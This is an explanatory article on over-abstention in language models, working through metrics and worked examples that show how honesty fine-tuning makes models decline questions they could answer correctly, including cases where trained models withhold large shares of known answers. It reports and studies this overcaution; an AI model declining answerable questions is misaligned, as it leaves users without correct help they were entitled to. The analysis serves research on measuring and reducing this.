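# Over-abstention and lost helpfulness after honesty fine-tuning of language models

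## What abstention training is and why it can cost correct answers

Abstention training fine-tunes (further trains) an existing language model to reply "I don't know" where it would otherwise give a wrong answer. Developers use it to reduce hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce when they lack a fact. The training often also makes the model decline questions it could have answered correctly.

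SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions with one agreed answer each. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains its grading with the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. Suppose a model answers "Wout Weghorst" before abstention training and "I don't know" after it. The second reply is an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or is too unsure. It is also an over-abstention, because the model would have answered correctly. If the earlier answer had been "Virgil van Dijk", the same "I don't know" would have been an improvement. A user who sees only the trained model's reply cannot tell which of the two happened.

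Researchers need the model from before abstention training as a reference. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) labels a test question "known" if that model answers it correctly and "unknown" if it does not. Ideal training would keep the model answering every known question and replace every wrong answer with an abstention.

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 45 of them right. Its coverage is 60%. Its risk, the share of wrong answers among the questions it answers, is 25%, and its attempted-answer accuracy is 75%. Its overall accuracy, which counts an abstention as not correct, is 45%. Suppose training then turns ten of the 60 answers into abstentions. If all ten were wrong, risk falls to 10% and overall accuracy stays at 45%. If all ten were right, risk rises to 30% and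 overall accuracy drops to 35%. Coverage falls to 50% in both cases, so we can't tell from coverage alone whether the training worked.

A safety refusal differs from abstaining for lack of knowledge, because the model declines a request it judges harmful, whatever it knows about the subject. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" for both, so a reader of the wider literature has to check which one a figure counts.

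### Why developers train models to decline

Some hallucinations begin in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. A model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, for facts without such patterns, a pretrained model's rate of false statements should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It can still avoid those errors by declining to give a date.

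Later stages of training could teach a model to decline, but most tests reward guessing. The usual benchmark awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a wrong answer and an abstention score the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web summary of the preprint, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know, which has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it guesses "September 10" and no chance if it admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam without negative marking. They imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets the higher score. Developers who tune their models to such scores in effect select for guessing.

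The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the exam analogy cannot show how much of a real model's guessing it explains. That depends on how closely developers train towards benchmark scores. The analogy does explain why a developer who wants fewer false statements has to train for abstention on purpose and accept a result that may look worse on a leaderboard.

OpenAI gives an example with two of its small reasoning models, tested on SimpleQA without web access. The shares of correct and wrong answers come from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a safety and evaluation document. The last two rows of the table are calculated by division.

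| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Risk (wrong, of questions answered) | 54% | 76% |

By overall accuracy the older o4-mini wins by two points. It also gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

The table compares two models of different generations, not one model before and after training, so the two-point difference in accuracy doesn't measure the effect of abstention. The figures also don't show how many of the declined questions gpt-5-thinking-mini would have got right. If it had guessed at all of them and been right one time in ten, its overall accuracy would have been about 27%, and abstaining would have lowered its accuracy by five points rather than two.

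A comparison of two older models looks less favourable to the cautious one. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35.0% of SimpleQA questions unattempted, answered 28.9% correctly and got 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, answering 38.2% correctly and 60.8% wrongly. Claude made fewer errors, but its share of correct answers was also about nine percentage points lower. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does.

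### The break-even threshold

Let a correct answer score +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the cost of an error measured against the value of a correct answer. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*)L.

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice when *p* − (1 − *p*)L is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + L) > L, and so

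*p* > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold. When the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer (L = 1), the threshold is 1/2, and a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. When the penalty is three times the reward (L = 3), the threshold is 3/4. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 when L = 1, so the model should give it, but the expected score falls to 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 when L = 3, so the model should abstain. Grading by accuracy alone sets both L and the threshold to zero, so any guess with some chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining, as in the exam argument.

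The reasoning is decades older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and related its error rate to its reject rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) restates the model in terms of losses, so that the system should abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the fixed loss from rejecting. The scoring above gives the same rule. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L. Answering therefore has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)(1 + L), which exceeds 1 exactly when *p* is below L/(1 + L).

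Under this scoring, OpenAI's two models are equal when 0.22 − 0.26L = 0.24 − 0.75L, which gives L = 0.02/0.49, or about 0.04. So gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better of the two if a wrong answer does more than a twenty-fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. The numerator is a small difference between rounded percentages, so the true value could lie anywhere from 0.02 to about 0.06. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists o4-mini's results to three decimals, 0.234 correct and 0.750 wrong, which would put L near 0.03. The exact value hardly matters, because few people who ask a factual question would consider a wrong answer so harmless. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 0.38, and at that level a user might reasonably prefer either. For example, someone brainstorming quiz questions that they will check anyway could well want the model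 that guesses.

When the penalty for a wrong answer rises to L = 1, however, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0 and beat them both. These negative scores do not carry over to the questions people ordinarily ask, because SimpleQA is hard by design and includes a question only if at least one of four trial answers from OpenAI models was wrong. But always abstaining can be the best-scoring policy for a model that cannot tell which of its answers are right, and penalizing errors does not by itself teach a model to do so.

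### How a model learns to decline

Developers have two main ways of training the model itself. The first is supervised fine-tuning on labels. The developer asks the model questions with known answers, then pairs each question with the correct answer if the model got it right, or with "I don't know" if the model was wrong or uncertain. The model then trains on these pairs. R-Tuning is a well-known example. Developers hope the model learns a general tendency to decline when it lacks knowledge, rather than a list of questions to decline. Wen and colleagues report conflicting findings on whether this ability carries over to new subjects and other models. They also cite two studies in which supervised fine-tuning made models more conservative and increased the number of questions they wrongly declined.

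The other way to train abstention is with rewards. The developer lets the model produce replies, scores them, and adjusts the model towards replies that score well. A ternary reward uses the scoring rule from the previous section as the training signal, with separate values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. A related method, direct preference optimization, replaces explicit scores with pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The better reply is the correct answer when the model has the knowledge and "I don't know" when it lacks it. Wen and colleagues find that such preference training can undo some of the over-abstention left by supervised labels, but can also produce more of it if the preference data favour abstaining. Developers also reward related kinds of honesty. OpenAI placed gpt-5-thinking in tasks that it could not complete, for instance because a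 browsing tool was disabled or an image was missing, and rewarded it for admitting this.

Selective answering leaves the model unchanged. The model answers every question, a separate confidence estimator scores how likely each answer is to be correct, and the system withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. The score might come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or from the agreement between several answers to the same question. Like training, this can lose correct answers. If "Wout Weghorst" gets a low score, the user never sees it. But the model still produces the answer, so an operator can lower the threshold to recover it, or count how many correct answers the current threshold withholds. Both are harder once the model has been trained to reply "I don't know" itself.

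### Why the choice is between wrong answers and lost ones

In practice, a model's confidence on questions it gets right overlaps with its confidence on questions it gets wrong. No confidence threshold for abstaining can therefore remove every wrong answer and keep every correct one.

In a hypothetical example, a model that answers 100 questions gets 50 right: 36 of the 40 it answers with high confidence, 12 of the 30 with medium confidence, and 2 of the 30 with low confidence.

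| Questions the model answers | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost | Score at L = 0.5 | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 36 | 4 | 14 | 34 | 32 |
| High and middling | 48 | 22 | 2 | 37 | 26 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

At L = 1 the break-even threshold is 50%, so the model should decline the middling pile, where each answer has a 40% chance of being right. This loses twelve correct answers. Each is an over-abstention, even though declining the pile was the right decision given the confidence score. At L = 0.5 the threshold falls to a third, so the model should answer the same pile, which results in eighteen errors. Moving the threshold only trades lost correct answers against errors. Getting the twelve correct answers without the eighteen errors would take a better confidence score that could separate the two.

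Abstention training can do worse than this if it overshoots. Suppose the model also declines ten questions from the high-confidence pile, chosen roughly at random. It gives up nine correct answers to avoid one wrong one, a net loss of eight points at L = 1. Over-abstention therefore has two sources. Some of it comes from imprecise estimates of which questions the model can answer correctly, and no threshold would remove it without letting errors back in. The rest is more caution than the penalty for errors justifies, and better training could avoid it.

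There is decent evidence that models have a real but imprecise sense of whether their answers are correct. Wei and colleagues asked models to state a percentage confidence with each SimpleQA answer. Models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated their accuracy. The researchers also put each question to a model 100 times and found that answers that recurred more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, the best calibrated of the four models, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better calibrated. More knowledge doesn't automatically make the judgement easier. OpenAI notes that a small model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has some must work out whether it has enough to answer.

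Models can also be too cautious without any abstention training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected two-choice questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it, then removed that option and asked again. The models averaged about 66% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. When asked to explain their abstentions, they described the question as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. The paper concludes that the abstentions reflect bias rather than inability, but this seems too strong, because a model that knew the answers to a third of the questions and guessed randomly on the rest would score about the same. Whether the abstentions were mistakes again depends on L, since a 66% chance of being right justifies answering at L = 1 but not at L = 3.

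Fine-tuning for abstention has the same difficulty. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that it can leave a model either too conservative or still hallucinating. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for questions with retrieved documents, found that fine-tuning shifted the balance between attempting and abstaining but did not improve the trade-off between them.

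## How studies count the answers lost

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 correctly and 400 incorrectly. After abstention training, it declines to answer 500 of the 1,000. The table shows each question's outcome before and after training.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 435 | 15 | 150 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 45 | 350 | 400 |
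| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |

The model now over-abstains on 150 questions. It also gets 15 questions wrong that it used to get right, though not because of extra caution. It now correctly answers five questions it used to get wrong. Together, these changes reduce the number of right answers from 600 to 440.

Coverage is 50%. Risk has fallen from 40% to 12% (60 wrong answers out of 500), and attempted-answer accuracy has risen from 60% to 88%. Overall accuracy has dropped from 60% to 44%. The model withholds 25% of the answers it used to get right (150 of 600). A paper could accurately report the same 150 mistaken abstentions as 30% of all abstentions or as over-abstention on 15% of all questions. A hallucination rate is ambiguous in the same way, because the 60 wrong answers are 12% of the questions answered and 6% of all questions.

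### What an abstention is worth under each score

Any single score over all the questions has to place an abstention somewhere on the scale from a wrong answer to a right one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the usual scores do this implicitly. Overall accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so by that measure training has made the example model 16 points worse. The hallucination rate, taken over all questions, counts an abstention as favorably as a right answer. That rate has fallen from 40% to 6%, and it would reach zero if the model declined every question.

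Zhang and colleagues cite a "truthfulness" score, used for a reinforcement-learning method called TruthRL, that subtracts errors from accuracy. It places an abstention exactly halfway between a correct answer and an error. The example model scores 44 − 6 = 38 points, up from 20. This score is the break-even rule with L = 1, which may not suit a medical question.

Attempted-answer accuracy avoids the problem by leaving abstentions out, but then a model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 999 would score 100%. SimpleQA's F-score is meant to correct this by taking the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and attempted-answer accuracy, which stays close to the lower of the two. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, write it as 2*c*/(2 − *r*), where *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *r* the share declined. (In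 the rest of this section *c* stands for coverage and *r* for risk.) The example model's F-score is 0.88/1.5, or 58.7%, slightly below the 60% from before training. One more answer raises the score if its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score, or about 29% for the example model, so the F-score still rewards a good deal of guessing.

### Scores that compare the model with its earlier self

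None of the scores so far separates the 150 lost answers from the 350 avoided errors. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction by sorting questions by their outcomes before and after training, as in the first table.

Their prudence score is the trained model's abstention rate on questions that it failed to answer correctly both before and after training. In the example this is 350/(350 + 45), or 88.6%. The score excludes the five questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward. A question that the original model had already declined would count as a failure, but the example has none. The over-conservativeness score is the trained model's abstention rate on questions that it answered correctly before training, which is 150/(435 + 15 + 150), or 25%. The honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness, which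 gives (88.6 + 75)/2 = 81.8%.

A model could get a perfect prudence score by always abstaining, or a perfect over-conservativeness score by never abstaining. Averaging the two determines how many lost answers offset one avoided error, though Yang and colleagues don't state the ratio. Withholding one more wrong answer raises the honesty score by half of 1/395, and withholding one more right answer lowers it by half of 1/600. About one and a half lost answers therefore cancel one avoided error, which corresponds to a break-even threshold of 60%. This threshold equals the original model's accuracy because of how the score is constructed. To maximize the score, a model that started at 90% accuracy should decline whatever it is less than about 90% sure of, and one that started at 20% should answer anything above about 20%. Users' needs seem unlikely to change with the model's starting accuracy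 in this way.

The exchange rate matters in the published results. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model that originally answered 73.7% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. The version trained on ten sampled answers per question had the best honesty score, 75.9%, but withheld 15.9% of the answers the original model got right. A version trained to state its confidence in words scored 74.1% and withheld 10.7%. Per thousand questions, the ten-sample version lost about 38 more right answers than the confidence version. If both versions corrected equally many of the original model's errors, the ten-sample version withheld at most 23 more wrong answers. At L = 1, the additional right answers lost outweigh the additional wrong answers withheld.

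By design, the 15 answers that training turned from right to wrong do not lower the honesty score. Yang and colleagues regard such errors as forgetting rather than dishonesty and track them with overall accuracy instead. Their accuracy measure includes any reply that contains the correct answer, even with a disclaimer. A reply such as "I'm not able to say for certain, but perhaps Wout Weghorst" could therefore count as an abstention in the honesty score and as a correct answer in the accuracy measure.

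*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* starts from the same comparison but penalizes broken answers too. It uses two F1 scores, each the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall. For answering, precision is the share of given answers that are right (435 of 495, since the method has no cell for the five repaired answers), and recall is the share of formerly right questions that the model still gets right (435 of 600). For abstaining, precision is the share of abstentions that replace a wrong answer (350 of 500), and recall is the prudence score again (350 of 395). Written out in full,

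F1 for answering = 2 × 435 / (2 × 435 + 2 × 15 + 150 + 45) = 79.5%

F1 for abstaining = 2 × 350 / (2 × 350 + 150 + 45) = 78.2%.

The paper proposes the harmonic mean of these two, here 78.8%, as an overall reliability score. Each over-abstention lowers both the recall for answering and the precision for abstaining. Near the example's figures, one avoided error is worth about 1.06 lost right answers, so the score values an abstention at close to halfway between a wrong answer and a right one. This exchange rate changes with the model's original accuracy and with how much it abstains.

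Zhang and colleagues observe that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. Random withholding is therefore a useful test for all of these measures. The last column below shows the results for the original model with half of its answers discarded at random.

| Measure (%) | Before training | After training | Random half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
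| Coverage | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Risk | 40 | 12 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 60 | 44 | 30 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 40 | 6 | 20 |
| Accuracy minus errors | 20 | 38 | 10 |
| SimpleQA F-score | 60 | 58.7 | 40 |
| Prudence | 0 | 88.6 | 50 |
| Over-conservativeness | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Honesty | 50 | 81.8 | 50 |
| F1 for answering | 75 | 79.5 | 54.5 |
| F1 for abstaining | 0 | 78.2 | 44.4 |
| Combined F1 | 0 | 78.8 | 49.0 |

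The honesty score passes the test because it stays at 50% whether the model answers everything, abstains on everything or abstains at random on half the questions. The combined F1 fails because it is zero for a model that never abstains, so random abstention appears to raise the score by 49 points. A published combined F1 of around 50 may therefore reflect very little skill. In the semantic confidence paper, R-Tuning scored 49.5 on TriviaQA with a Llama 3 model whose original accuracy was 68.4%. Randomly discarding half of that model's original answers would have scored about 46.

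### Comparing models at the same answer rate

Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Out of 10,000 questions, the cautious model gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the bolder model gives 7,200 right and 800 wrong. The cautious model's hallucination rate is much lower (0.05% of all questions against 8%), but so is its overall accuracy (4.95% against 72%). The bolder model is better for a user unless an error does more than about 8.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

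This comparison still doesn't show which model is better at judging when to abstain. If the model that answers more often gave only the 5% of answers it was most confident in, it might also be 99% accurate, or better. Testing this requires a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on answered questions against the share of questions answered as the confidence threshold for answering changes.

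Suppose a confidence estimator ranks the 1,000 answers of the example model from before training, with these results:

| Most confident answers kept | Right | Wrong | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 245 | 5 | 2% | 355 |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 150 |
| 750 | 560 | 190 | 25% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 40% | 0 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Zhang and colleagues compute it by taking the risk for the most confident answer, then for the top two, and so on through all *N* answers, and averaging the *N* results. For the example model, a random ranking would give about 40%. A perfect ranking, with all 600 right answers ahead of all 400 wrong ones, would still give about 9%, because any coverage above 60% includes wrong answers. AURC therefore reflects both the quality of the ranking and the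 quality of the answers. It also weights every coverage level equally, even levels at which nobody would run the system.

A related measure, AUROC, depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the model's accuracy.

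A model that says "I don't know" on its own, without a threshold, has a single operating point instead of such a curve. The trained model in the example has 50% coverage and 12% risk. To compare such a model with selective answering, Zhang and colleagues count the trained model's answers and keep the same number of the other system's most confident answers, breaking ties at random. This is called matched coverage. In the example, the table shows that selective answering has a 10% risk at 500 answers. The training would have been wasted effort, since a threshold on the original model gives a risk two points lower.

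Comparing systems at matched coverage does not test whether half was a sensible share of questions to answer. The original model made only 400 errors, so any method that withholds 500 of its answers must withhold at least 100 correct ones. So 100 of the 150 lost answers result from the answer rate, and only 50 from declining the wrong questions. Those 100 do not show up in a comparison at 50% coverage because both systems lose them.

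### Splitting risk into answering and distinguishing

Why is the trained model's risk 12% rather than 10%? Zhang and colleagues derive an exact answer from a count of errors. The errors after training equal the errors before, minus the net number of answers repaired, minus the wrong answers withheld:

60 = 400 − (5 − 15) − 350.

Dividing everything by the number of answers still given turns this into a formula for risk,

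*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐₙₛ − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_dis,

where *c* is coverage and *r*₀ is the risk before any abstention. *G*ₐₙₛ, which the paper calls answering ability, is the number of repaired answers minus the number of broken ones, as a share of the answers given. *G*_dis, or distinguishing ability, is the share of abstentions that replace a wrong answer.

In the example, *r*₀/*c* is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, answering ability is (5 − 15)/500 = −0.02, and distinguishing ability is 350/500 = 0.70. Since (1 − *c*)/*c* equals 1 at half coverage, risk is 0.80 + 0.02 − 0.70 = 0.12, as expected. The trained model's risk is two points higher than that of selective answering entirely because of the answers it broke; its abstentions are exactly as good as the threshold's. At this coverage, random abstention would have a distinguishing ability of 40% and perfect abstention 80%, so 70% is respectable.

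Risk can fall after abstention training simply because the model has learned to answer better, which can be mistaken for better self-knowledge. The formula helps separate the two. Zhang and colleagues use it to argue that better answering largely explains TruthRL's advantage over selective answering with a strong confidence estimator.

The split is arithmetically exact, but it classifies abstentions by what the model would have answered before training. If training had taught the model the answers to 30 questions it used to get wrong, and the model then declined all 30, the formula would count them as 30 errors rightly avoided. Researchers would have to make the trained model answer those questions to discover that correct answers had been lost.

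### Forcing an answer to the declined questions

Pan and colleagues count lost answers by testing the model twice. In the first pass, the model may answer or decline. In the second, they repeat only the declined questions, with a prompt that tells the model always to answer, and grade the replies. A correct reply counts as an answer the model could have given the first time. The method doesn't require a copy of the model from before honesty fine-tuning, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial system.

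Suppose the example model is forced to answer the 500 questions it declined, and again gets 150 right and 350 wrong. It could then have answered 590 questions correctly in all, and it declined 150 of those, or 25.4%. In practice, the forced answers may not match the old model's. Comparison with the old model counts the correct answers lost through training, whereas forcing answers counts those the current model can give but declines to. The two counts differ where training has changed what the model can recall.

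Pan and colleagues use the two passes to compute a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more inclined to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means that its refusals are unrelated to difficulty. The researchers can't observe these probabilities in a single run, so they infer the correlation. They assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for how inclined the model is to decline it and one for how hard it is, and that the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The model declines when the first score passes a cut-off and errs when the second passes another. The researchers set the cut-offs from the observed refusal and error rates, then choose the *ρ* that best fits the observed overlap between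 the questions the model declined and those it got wrong. The index is then (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2).

In the example, the model declines 50% of questions and would get 41% wrong if it answered them all (350 it declined and 60 it attempted). If refusals were unrelated to errors, 20.5% of questions would be both declined and wrong. The actual figure is 35%, which gives a *ρ* of about 0.81 and an index of about 0.80. Real models scored much lower on SimpleQA, where 16 models from 2024 and 2025 ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

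The index is meant to stay the same when only a model's caution changes, and it mostly does. Pan and colleagues ran five models with four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. The index's standard deviation across prompts averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 22% for the F-score and 31% for overall accuracy. The index also correlated well (0.85) with a measure based on asking each question 100 times, which takes much more computation. That correlation is better evidence for the method than the paper's finding that a normal distribution fits the counts better than three alternatives, because a two-by-two table with fixed totals has only one free number, and almost any one-parameter distribution can be tuned to match it. The claim that the index ranks models consistently is less well supported. Across eight test settings, its rankings agreed less than the F-score's did (0.47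 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they agreed more only after the researchers controlled for accuracy and refusal rate.

Because the index ignores the overall level of caution, it places no value on an abstention, and a model can score high while losing many answers. Claude Sonnet 4 shares the top score, yet in that test it declined 85% of the questions and answered only 9% of all the questions correctly. Applying the paper's formula in reverse to these rounded figures suggests that it would have got roughly a quarter of the questions right if forced to answer, so it withheld about two-thirds of its right answers. The test prompts invited refusal, so this is not its everyday behaviour. The second-pass count is a better measure of lost helpfulness than the index.

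### Where a forced answer misleads

Some forced answers are right by luck. These still count as over-abstentions, but they aren't evidence that declining was a mistake. If the 500 declined questions had been multiple-choice with four options, a model that knew none of the answers would still get about 125 right. A score of 150 would suggest that the model knew only about 33 of the answers. Open questions leave less room for luck, but a model asked for a footballer's nationality can still do well by guessing a large footballing country. Studies can avoid this problem by using questions the model clearly knows how to answer. Yang and colleagues built a set of 1,000 questions that the original model had generated itself and answered correctly every time they tested it. The version with the best honesty score declined 9.4% of them, and luck is unlikely to explain those losses.

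Answers also vary from one sample to the next. Pan and colleagues sample with some randomness, so a question that the model gets right half the time may count as lost in one run and as rightly declined in another. This variation can also be mistaken for an effect of training. If the model has an even chance of getting each of 200 of the 1,000 questions right, asking an unchanged model twice will turn about 50 right answers wrong and about 50 wrong answers right, which is more than the 15 and 5 in the example. Always taking the model's most probable next word removes most of this variation. Zhang and colleagues did so, but in two of 27 comparisons the net number of right answers still shifted between runs, by up to 0.3% of the answers given. It would be sounder to ask each declined question many times and count it as a harmful loss only if the share of right replies exceeded the break-even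 threshold.

The forcing prompt may itself change the answers. Pan and colleagues found that whether an answer was right stayed the same across different prompts more than 90% of the time. But they could compare only questions that the model had answered under both prompts. The second pass covers questions that the model had declined, and its answers to those are probably less stable. If the model still declines in the second pass, they count the reply as wrong. They say that most models rarely do this, but a model with heavy abstention training might do it more often, and its lost answers would then go uncounted.

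Finally, the count depends on the grader, which is usually another language model because there are thousands of replies to grade. Zhang and colleagues compared their grader, gpt-oss-20b, with human judgements on 300 outputs. It rejected 25 answers that people had marked right and accepted one that they had not. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly rejected one and wrongly accepted 21. A strict grader hides lost answers because it marks some of the original model's right answers as wrong, so declining those questions after training looks like good judgement. Suppose the grader in the example missed one right answer in ten. The original model would then have had about 667 right answers, not 600, and 67 of its 400 supposed errors would have been right. If the trained model declined those 67 as often as other right answers, the true loss would be about 167. If it declined them as often as the other supposed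 errors, the loss would be above 200. The wrongful rejections by gpt-oss-20b were spread almost evenly over outputs from the original model, an accuracy-trained one and an abstention-trained one (eight, nine and eight), so they should distort comparisons between models less than the absolute count of answers lost.

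## How "I don't know" labels teach a model to decline too much

Supervised abstention training starts by finding out which training questions the model can already answer. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. The developer puts each training question to the model, often ten times with some randomness, and grades the answers.
2. For each question, the developer compares the share of correct answers with a cut-off.
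3. If the share reaches the cut-off, the training target is a correct answer. If it falls short, the target is "I don't know".
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on these pairs of questions and targets.

The third step turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no label, and much of the over-abstention starts there.

### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked the model each question only once, so they needed no cut-off. They labelled a question certain if the model's answer matched the reference answer, and uncertain if it didn't. In their main version, the training target is always the correct answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", so the model still answers every question. They also tried replacing the answer to every uncertain question with one of sixteen phrases such as "It is not known". Only this second version can lose answers, and some later papers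 describe R-Tuning this way. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, chose R-Tuning for its "broad adoption" and assigned "I don't know" to every question the model got wrong.

The R-Tuning paper doesn't count the questions that the original model got right but the trained model declined, though the number can be calculated from its results. The paper reports how many questions the trained model answered and how often the original model was right on those same questions. Subtracting those correct answers from the original model's total gives the number lost.

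| Test questions | Model | Original accuracy | Coverage after training | Attempted-answer accuracy after training | Original right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar domains | LLaMA-7B | 37.8% | 44.1% | 86.0% | 16% |
| ParaRel, new domains | LLaMA-7B | 34.4% | 28.1% | 69.5% | 49% |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | LLaMA-7B | 26.8% | 9.6% | 46.4% | 85% |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | LLaMA-13B | 41.4% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 43% |

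The 85% is probably not alarming, because MMLU is a four-option exam and a model with 26.8% accuracy barely beats chance. Most of its right answers were lucky guesses. Even for the larger model, luck could account for nearly half of the right answers. Luck matters less on ParaRel, which asks open questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. There, the share of right answers withheld tripled when questions came from domains the training data had not covered.

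### How the cut-off relabels half-known questions

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built an "Idk" dataset of questions and target replies by sampling ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model. Their default cut-off of 1.0 meant that a question counted as known only if all ten answers were correct. If the model got a question right nine times out of ten, the training target was still a fixed reply saying that it didn't know the answer.

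A small example shows what this does. Suppose a model's results on 100 training questions are as follows.

| Correct answers out of ten | Questions | Right answers expected from one attempt at each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 0 | 23 | 0 |

If the model learns its labels perfectly and meets similar questions later, the cut-off alone determines how many it answers.

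| Cut-off | Answered | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77 | 60 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 58 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 52 | 3 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 1.0 gives up twelve right answers to avoid three wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. More generally, a cut-off is a break-even threshold, so 0.5 suits a penalty of L = 1 and 0.9 suits L = 9. No finite penalty justifies a cut-off of 1.0.

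Ten samples also measure the model's knowledge only roughly. If the model has a 95% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). A test that requires ten correct answers would therefore give about 40% of such questions the "I don't know" label by chance.

Cheng and colleagues varied the cut-off from 0.1 to 1.0. As it rose, the trained model's share of right answers fell and its share of correct abstentions grew. Its "truthful rate", the share of questions it either answers correctly or declines when the label says unknown, kept improving. They concluded that a high cut-off helps the model tell what it knows from what it doesn't, but the truthful rate can't support that if the test labels change with the cut-off, as the paper's definitions suggest. In the example above, a model that declined every question would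 have a truthful rate of 23% at a cut-off of 0.2 and 60% at a cut-off of 1.0, without distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't.

### Declining more than the labels ask

The cut-off explains only part of the loss. At the default setting, 45.05% of Cheng and colleagues' test questions counted as known. After supervised training, the outcomes were:

| Share of all test questions | Labelled known | Labelled unknown |
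|---|---|---|
| Declined | 19.24% | 46.19% |
| Answered | 25.81% | 8.76% |

The model declined 65% of the questions, although the labels called for it to decline 55%. It declined 43% of the questions it had previously answered correctly in all ten attempts, a loss too large to be explained by luck or partial knowledge. The answers it did give became more reliable, with a risk of 17%.

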